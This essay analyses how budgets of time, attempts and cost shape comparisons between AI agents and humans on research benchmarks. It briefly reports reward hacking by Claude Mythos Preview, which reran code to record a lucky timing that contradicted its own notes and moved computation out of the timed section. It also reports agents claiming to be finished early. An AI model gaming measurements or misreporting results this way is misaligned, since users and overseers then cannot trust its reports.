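Giving agents and humans the same number of hours doesn't ensure that both use them. In the basic scaffold used by Starace and colleagues, most models often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then removed the option to stop and changed the prompts to encourage work in small steps. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%, so which model looked closer to the human level depended on the scaffold.

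### The argument for adequate labour

People at METR have argued that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because the agents use so few tokens. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (joelbkr, 2026) calls an agent's labour "adequate" if the agent can keep using tokens until its score stops rising. For someone who cares about cost, the limit is the point where the agent costs more than a person would for the same task.

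WeirdML is a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks. Its creator estimates that each would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but an agent's run costs at most a few dollars. On PostTrainBench, the only human comparison is with the base models' official post-training, which cost orders of magnitude more than the agents' tokens.

In the main PaperBench test, agents had a 12-hour limit and people had four times as long, as joelbkr points out. But when Starace and colleagues compared o1 with people, they gave it 36 hours, and its score levelled off long before the end. In the same post, joelbkr accepts that the 12-hour limit may have been reasonable for models of early 2025 but expects those of April 2026 to make better use of a larger budget, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from *PaperBench*'s own results.

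The argument draws on METR's experience with RE-Bench. The team thought the benchmark's tasks were far beyond models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When scores rose with the number of attempts, the team expected the curve to flatten soon. It seemed to bend slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but the bend disappeared with more data.

Progress within a single attempt on RE-Bench still levels off, so an agent with a longer time limit can get the same gains only with a scaffold that chains short attempts together. Such a scaffold relies on scores the agent can see as it works.

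The same scaffold would not work as well on PaperBench, because agents there never see the list of requirements. After ten attempts at a paper, an agent would have to judge for itself which replication was best. The case for adequate labour is therefore stronger for tasks with a visible score. However, joelbkr writes that METR doesn't yet know which tasks benefit from much larger token budgets.

Even a visible score can mislead an agent if it is noisy. While optimising a program for a user at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them reruns of the same code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the program had not become faster and the model's own notes put the stable median at about 7.58.

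### How much more attempts can add

A commenter on joelbkr's post objects that the returns to methods like best-of-k are logarithmic at best. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of attempts adds the same amount to the score, so equal gains take more and more attempts. The commenter expects actual returns to be somewhat worse.

The expected best score from k attempts supports this if scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. Exactly logarithmic growth requires a distribution in which very high scores are more common, such as the exponential distribution, where each doubling of the number of attempts eventually adds about 0.69 standard deviations. If very high scores were even more common, the best score would grow faster for a while, but a score that cannot exceed 100%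 must eventually level off.

The objection limits joelbkr's argument without refuting it. Suppose an agent's run costs $3 and a person would charge $300 for the same task. The agent can make 100 attempts for what the person would charge, and if its scores have a standard deviation of four points, the best attempt will be about ten points above its average. Another 9,900 attempts would cost $29,700 and add only five or six points. An agent that is far cheaper than a person can thus gain a good deal from repeated attempts before it reaches the person's cost, but not much from further attempts.

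People may benefit more than agents from a large budget. On PaperBench, people were still improving long after o1 had levelled off. If an agent's score rises only with the logarithm of its spending while a person's rises steadily, the agent can outscore the person on a small budget but fall behind on a large one.

### Matching by deadline, working hours or cost

The PaperBench results show that the winner can depend on how agents and humans are compared. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour run by o1 cost about $400 in model fees, so a 36-hour run would cost about $1,200 if the cost grew in proportion to time. At the hypothetical rate of $100 an hour that they used for expert graders, $1,200 would pay for 12 hours of a researcher's time.

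| What both sides have in common | Person | o1 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 working hours | 36 hours, over several days | One 36-hour run | Person |
| A deadline 36 hours after the start | At most 16 hours, over two working days | One 36-hour run | o1 |
| A cost of $1,200 | 12 hours | One 36-hour run | o1 |
| A cost of $4,800 | 48 hours | Twelve 12-hour runs | Person |

The first three rows follow from the fact that the people overtook o1 after 24 hours of work. The last row is a rough estimate based on how much o1's scores varied between runs on the same paper. The best of 12 runs would probably score between 35% and 37%, still below the people's 41.4%, and reaching that score would require an oracle to pick the best run.

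The human score is the best of three people's attempts, but the table counts only one person's work. Counting the week that the two other people spent on each paper would raise the human cost and favour o1. Leaving out the hours when experiments ran unattended would lower that cost.

Matching by deadline suits urgent work, such as finding out by tomorrow why a training run keeps crashing. Working hours are easy to count, but the amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. The same model can do more in the same time if a company serves it on faster chips or lets it direct dozens of helpers, as OpenAI did with Astra.

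Matching budgets by cost comes closest to the choice an AI company faces between hiring a researcher and running more agents. Joelbkr prefers this comparison for questions about automated research and expects agents to look even better under it. However, the result can quickly go out of date. If the price of tokens halves, an agent gets twice as many attempts for the same money, and its score rises without any change in the model.

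The budget should also include the cost of preparing the agent. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which measured how well agents can speed up machine learning code, took about four engineer-weeks. With a purpose-built scaffold, o3-mini-high made the code run 1.81 times as fast, and taking the best model for each problem gave 2.01 times. METR argues that testers should put in effort in proportion to the economic value of the work, and that four engineer-weeks cost far less than faster code would be worth to even a small AI project. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $16,000, which would be most of the cost of a single task but only $16 per task if spread over a thousand.

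### What lies behind a 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up.

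The human figure is the time needed to reach a certain level. It doesn't show how far the researcher would get with more time, so it doesn't establish that Claude is 13 times better. A speed-up of 4 times is two doublings, and 52 times is 5.7. A researcher who kept doubling the speed at the same rate would reach 52 times after 11 to 23 hours. It would probably take much longer, because the easiest improvements usually come first, but the comparison still depends heavily on when the researcher stops.

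Anthropic's article doesn't give a time limit, token budget or number of attempts for Claude. If Claude needed one hour, it was much faster than the researcher and almost certainly cheaper. If it needed 100 hours at o1's PaperBench rate of about $33 an hour, it cost about $3,300, the same as paying a researcher for 33 hours, and nobody has reported what a researcher would achieve in that time.

The 52 is an average, so the number of attempts affects it less than it would affect a maximum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview uses the highest score for another task in the same set, training a four-legged robot. That score will tend to rise with more trials even if the model stays the same.

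Anthropic also removed trials in which its checks found a problem. In one case, Mythos Preview had moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, leaving almost nothing to measure. Without these checks, a few false results could have greatly raised the average.

Anthropic warns against relying on the 52-fold speed-up. The figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The company considers comparisons between models, and between a model and a person on the same code, more informative. Comparisons between models also need equal budgets, but budgets can differ by accident. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could use a million, and reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6.

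Anthropic gives more information about budgets for another experiment, which tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method is scored by how much of the performance gap it closes between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation.

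If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many working hours. At $100 an hour, the researchers' time would have cost $8,000, less than half of what the agents spent. The agents did so much better that a larger human budget might not have closed the gap, but the experiment can't show that. People also chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

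Sometimes the agent has the smaller budget. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning task, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four insights. Anthropic describes the model as severely time-constrained, since the experiments took so long that it could run only a few, and treats the result as a lower bound.

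### Time limits and time horizons

A time limit restricts how long the agent runs, while METR's time horizon is measured in human working time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, but it may take one hour or twenty to finish a task that takes a person 12 hours.

An agent's running time is easy to confuse with the time a task takes a person. Anthropic writes that METR found Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", which sounds like a running time, but a footnote describes METR's measure in terms of success on tasks. In an example from Anthropic's work, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of crashes in tens of thousands of training jobs, a task the company says would normally take two to three days. A three-hour limit would have given the agent enough time to finish, but would have been far too short for a person.

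Anthropic's test thresholds also work like time horizons. Anthropic treats a speed-up of more than 4 times on the training task as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, however long Claude took. On PaperBench, o1's 12-hour limit does not measure the size of the task, which takes experts at least several days.

An agent's measured time horizon can still depend on its time limit and number of attempts. If an agent needs two hours for tasks that take people 12 hours, a one-hour limit makes it fail all of them and shortens its horizon. Extra attempts lengthen the horizon if the tester counts only the best one. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each 12-hour task has a 12-hour horizon with one attempt. With two independent attempts it would solve 75% of those tasks, so the tester would report a longer horizon.

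## How can results obtained with different budgets be compared?

The difference between two agents' published scores rarely shows which agent is better. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that MLE-bench results almost always come from different models and hardware and rarely rest on more than three runs. The difference can also be smaller than the amount by which one agent's scores vary between runs.

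The leaderboard that Chan and colleagues maintain has many such pairs. These entries come from a version whose newest result is from February 2026.

| Agent | Model | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 hours | 61.3% |
| PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 52.0% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
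| R&D-Agent | o3 and GPT-4.1 | 24 hours | 30.2% |

R&D-Agent scored higher when given half the time, presumably because its developers had switched to a better model. MLEvolve and PiEvolve tied, although MLEvolve had half as much time. The leaderboard has no column for hardware, so a reader can't tell from it whether MLEvolve made better use of its time or had a faster GPU.

The two PiEvolve entries come closest to a controlled test of the time limit. If each covers three runs per competition, as OpenAI recommends, the 24-hour entry won 21 more medals than the 12-hour entry, out of 225 runs each. But some PiEvolve runs were incomplete, and both scores count the missing results as failures. If more results were missing at 12 hours than at 24, some of that difference would be due to the missing results, not the extra time.

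A new system can also differ from its rivals in several ways at once. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 78.2% for HMA, a system in which two agents with different models take turns working on the same files. HMA had a six-hour limit and one A10 GPU. Its medal rate was 8.0 percentage points higher than that of the strongest open-source system the paper cites, which had four times as long. Extra time can't explain HMA's lead, but better models could.

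The choice of model can greatly affect the results. On 16 competitions, DeepSeek's standard scaffold with a six-hour limit won medals in 16.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in 77.1% with its successor, V4.1-Flash. ScienceFlow, with 24 hours, was 8.3 percentage points ahead of that scaffold with the older model and 8.3 points behind it with the newer one. The best evidence for having agents take turns is that HMA's pairs scored 6.4 points higher on average than the agents in them did alone.

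### HASTE's 12 hours

*Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) reports a medal rate of 77.3% on the 22 low-complexity competitions, with 12 hours per competition. Its system, HASTE, writes down lessons after each competition and loads the relevant ones in later competitions.

HASTE reached 77.3% after a second round of runs. Its first attempts won medals in nine of 22 competitions, or 40.9%. Kim and colleagues then reran only the 13 competitions without a medal, using the lessons collected so far, and won eight more. At up to 12 hours per run, the 35 runs could take up to 420 hours, compared with 264 for a single pass. The total is uncertain because the paper elsewhere mentions 25 main runs without explaining the difference.

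Even 420 hours is less than the 528 hours that one pass with a 24-hour limit can take. The choice of which competitions to rerun is a bigger problem. Only the hidden test scores show where HASTE had missed a medal, so someone using it on a new problem would not know whether to run it again. The nine earlier medals also counted without those competitions being rerun. Given the results of the 13 reruns, a complete second pass would have scored 77.3% only if HASTE had won all nine again.

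Some of the eight new medals might have come from a second try without any lessons. Kim and colleagues did not test this on all 13 competitions, but a smaller experiment suggests that it is possible. They ran HASTE without lessons on eight competitions, and it won five medals, the same number as in its first attempts at those eight. It gained a gold for diagnosing eye disease, one of the three competitions where it had first failed to win a medal, and lost a silver for predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed.

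With lessons, HASTE won medals in all eight competitions. In that experiment, however, it could also load lessons from earlier attempts at the same competition. Kim and colleagues kept such lessons out of the 13 reruns. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the rise from 40.9% to 77.3% came from lessons learned in other competitions.

### Separating learning from another chance

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for testing agents that learn from their failures. It calls an attempt a "complete trial".

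- An attempt starts when the testers reset the task. It ends with success, failure or the limit on the number of actions.
- The agent has up to six attempts and stops at its first success.
- After a failure, the agent may keep its record of that attempt and any notes it wrote, but it can't return to a point halfway through.
- The testers report model calls and tokens separately and don't count them as attempts.
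- All methods share the same first attempt, so they differ only in what they do after it fails.

The baseline for each method is an agent that retries with no memory of earlier attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4 nano met 39 of 100 shopping goals within six attempts when it only retried, and 55 when it wrote a reflection after each failure and read it before the next attempt. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, reflections lowered the result from 50 to 46.

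Without a comparison to plain retries, a tester could easily mistake the luck of extra attempts for learning. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent with reflections went from 36 correct answers after one attempt to 49 after five. The same agent reached 50 by retrying without reflections.

A similar test of HASTE would rerun the 13 failed competitions without lessons, taking up to 156 more hours, and compare the results with those of the reruns that used lessons. Stopping at the first success suits tasks where the user can see that the agent has succeeded. On MLE-bench, it would require using the hidden test scores again.

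### Reporting extra attempts separately

When companies announce that an AI system has solved an open problem in mathematics, they rarely disclose the failures or the cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark has 68 open conjectures from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős and others. An AI agent must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

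Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, for a score of 3%, and four other models solved none.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra that used larger budgets and varied scaffolds. The model solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, but Epoch AI kept the official score at 3% and listed the other results separately.

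| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The table shows that every solution to the two problems in the official score cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. Repeating the $300 attempts would therefore probably not have solved those three, though this is only a guess because there were so few attempts.

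The costs in the table leave out failed attempts. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. The three additional problems therefore cost about $67,000 each to solve, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Epoch AI also made 172 attempts at the remaining problems without solving any.

### A procedure for comparing agents

Chan and colleagues ask developers to report the model, the scaffold, the hardware, the running time, any internet access and any Kaggle solutions in the prompts. They don't ask for the number of attempts or the rule for choosing an answer, which a comparison also needs.

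1. Define an attempt and state what carries over from one to the next. HMA clears the agents' context after at most five experiments but keeps their files, so all its sessions on one competition form a single attempt.
2. Use the same model and hardware for both agents. An A10 has 24 GB of memory, while HASTE ran on an L40S with 48 GB and Brilliantov and colleagues used an A100 with 80 GB.
3. Tell the agents their time limit, and run them separately for each limit, because agents plan for the time they expect to have.
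4. Match the total budget, including failed runs, reruns and any runs that produced lessons for later ones.
5. Report the scores under self-selection and oracle selection side by side.
6. Plot the score against the budget. In the tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, the scaffold AiScientist trailed for most of a 24-hour run and caught up quickly in the last four hours. A single comparison at hour 20 would have missed this.
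7. Compare the agents task by task, and give an interval for the average difference.

Someone who has only published results can't carry out all of these steps, but can still use them to find out which conclusions hold.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers test their systems on the same 30 MLE-bench competitions, with the same model and type of GPU. One reports that System A won medals in 50% of the competitions with a 24-hour limit. The other reports that System B won medals in 60% with a six-hour limit. B seems both better and four times as fast.

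A's score is an average over three runs per competition, and A chose its own submissions. B had six attempts at each competition, and its developer credited it with a medal if any attempt earned one. B's 60% therefore took up to 36 hours per competition and relied on oracle selection. This table shows the distribution of B's medals.

| Medals in six attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
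| Number of competitions | 12 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

B won 57 medals in 180 attempts, so its pass@1 is 31.7%. Without further work, we can conclude that one 24-hour attempt by A did better than one six-hour attempt by B on these competitions. The claim that B reaches 60% in six hours does not hold.

B should have four attempts to match A's 24 hours. If B's developer had published only pass@1 and pass@6, the concavity of pass@k would imply that pass@4 is between 48.7% and 60%. A's 50% falls inside this range, so these bounds wouldn't be enough to tell which system is ahead.

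B's score rose by an average of 5.7 points per additional attempt between the first and the sixth, and each later attempt can add at most that much. Its pass@8, which corresponds to 48 hours, is therefore at most 71.3%. If B's developer claimed that B would reach 75% in 48 hours, a reader could reject the claim, because B would need at least nine attempts, or 54 hours.

The table lets us calculate pass@4 exactly, so the bounds are unnecessary. If one of the six attempts at a competition earned a medal, a random group of four attempts has a 2/3 chance of including it. The chance of including at least one medal is 14/15 if two attempts earned medals and 100% if three or more did. Averaging this chance over all 30 competitions gives a pass@4 of 53.8%.

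This is still an oracle score, while A's 50% is not. If B's developer saved the validation scores, they can pick the attempt with the highest validation score from each group of four and check whether it won a medal. A's developer can check how many of A's runs contained any submission worth a medal. Suppose the two developers get these results.

| 24 hours in total | System A, one attempt | System B, four attempts |
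|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| Oracle selection | 54.4% | 53.8% |

Someone who can recognise a good solution has little reason to prefer either system, but someone who has to rely on validation scores might do better with A. If B's developer had not saved the validation scores, a reader would know only that B's score under self-selection can't exceed 53.8% and that a random pick would give 31.7%.

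The developers would need new runs to find out how B would do in one 24-hour attempt, or how A would do with a six-hour limit, because neither can be calculated from these results. A's score six hours into a 24-hour run can't replace a score from a six-hour run, because A was planning for 24 hours. The developers would also need new runs to find out whether the result holds for another model.

### How much few tasks can show

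A's lead of six points under self-selection amounts to fewer than two of the 30 competitions. The tester can estimate the uncertainty in this lead from the difference between the two systems' results on each competition. If these 30 differences have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average difference has a standard error of 35/√30, or 6.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to 19 points, so B could easily be the better system on other competitions of this kind.

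The interval would be even wider if the developers had used different competitions. When both systems attempt the same competitions, very easy and impossible ones have almost no effect on the comparison, because both systems get the same result. With two separate sets of 30, the standard error could be as high as 13 points.

This table shows the uncertainty of a single score, assuming one pass, a medal rate of 60%, and competitions drawn at random from a large set of similar ones.

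| Competitions | Effect of one competition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.3 points | 12.2 points |
| 22 | 4.5 points | 10.4 points |
| 30 | 3.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 75 | 1.3 points | 5.7 points |

The errors on the MLE-bench leaderboard are much smaller because they measure only how results vary between runs on the same competitions. For example, Famou-Agent 2.0 scored 40.00% with an error of 0.00 on the 15 high-complexity competitions because every run won medals in six of them. This is little evidence of how the agent would do on 15 other competitions.

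These errors can still help identify rankings that mean very little. MLEvolve scores 80.3% on the 22 low-complexity competitions, with an error of 1.52 points. Three runs with 17, 18 and 18 medals give exactly these figures. HASTE's score of 77.3% corresponds to 17 medals, the same number as in MLEvolve's worst run.

Medals are especially unreliable in three of the low-complexity competitions, which the repository lists as known problems because the top and median human scores are almost the same. In one, on detecting toxic comments, Kim and colleagues report a bronze medal for a score of 0.987 and no medal for 0.985. Reporting the scores as well as the medals would show how close such results are.

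More runs reduce the uncertainty from luck within each competition, but not the uncertainty from the choice of competitions. With a standard deviation of 35 points, the tester in the example would need about 130 competitions to narrow the interval to six points either side, but MLE-bench has only 75.

### The cost of a fair comparison

Few researchers can afford to repeat every published result. One pass over MLE-bench, at 24 hours per competition, takes 1,800 GPU-hours, which cost between $1,800 and $6,375 at the A100 prices that Brilliantov and colleagues give. The recommended three passes cost up to $19,125, excluding tokens. Estimating pass@8 from 16 runs per competition, as OpenAI did for o1-preview, takes 28,800 GPU-hours.

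The missing test in the worked example costs less. Running System B three times for 24 hours on each of the 30 competitions takes 2,160 GPU-hours, which costs between $2,160 and $7,650 at the same prices.

Testers often save money by using only the 22 low-complexity competitions, which take 528 GPU-hours per pass, but this can distort a comparison of time limits. When PiEvolve's limit rose from 12 to 24 hours, its medal rate rose by 6.1 points on the low-complexity competitions, less than half the 13.2-point gain on the medium-complexity ones.

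### Comparing agents at equal cost

Two systems given the same number of hours can use very different numbers of tokens. In the experiment on eight competitions, HASTE also ran with all 159 of its lessons in the prompt at once. It won five medals, the same number as with no lessons, but wrote 3.78 million tokens instead of 1.86 million. The two versions did equally well for the same hours, but with the same budget of written tokens, the version without lessons could make about twice as many attempts.

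Testers can also use cost as a common unit to compare systems that use different models, numbers of GPUs or helper agents. The cost should include preparation, such as the earlier runs that produced HASTE's lessons.

The main objection to comparing budgets in money is that prices change. They also differ between buyers, and an AI company may pay far less to run its own model than a customer would. A bill may not reflect use at all. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on a fixed-price subscription, so their token counts are more informative than what they paid.

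In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI measures spending at each model's standard prices. If those prices aren't public at the time of the test, it recalculates the cost later and counts a solution only if it cost no more than $300.

This makes the accounting consistent, but a score at a fixed cost still depends on the date because prices change. GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247. If prices had been 25% higher, the second would have cost $309, which is over the limit, and the model would have solved one problem instead of two. If prices fell by half, recalculating the old costs would not show what the model could have solved with the money left over. The agent can also check its remaining budget, so it might have worked differently from the start.

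Changes in relative prices are harder to allow for. The same difference in token costs is a larger share of the total cost when GPU rental is cheaper. In the tests with GLM 5.2, the minimal agent's tokens cost about $10 more per run than AiScientist's. The minimal agent's total cost was therefore 39% higher with the cheapest GPU rental and 12% higher with the most expensive.

If testers publish the number of tokens read, written and reread from the cache, and the GPU-hours for each type of chip, anyone can recalculate the cost of old runs at new prices. Plotting score against these quantities also shows whether one agent leads at every budget or only at some. If the lead changes with the budget, a fall in prices can change which agent scores higher for the same money.
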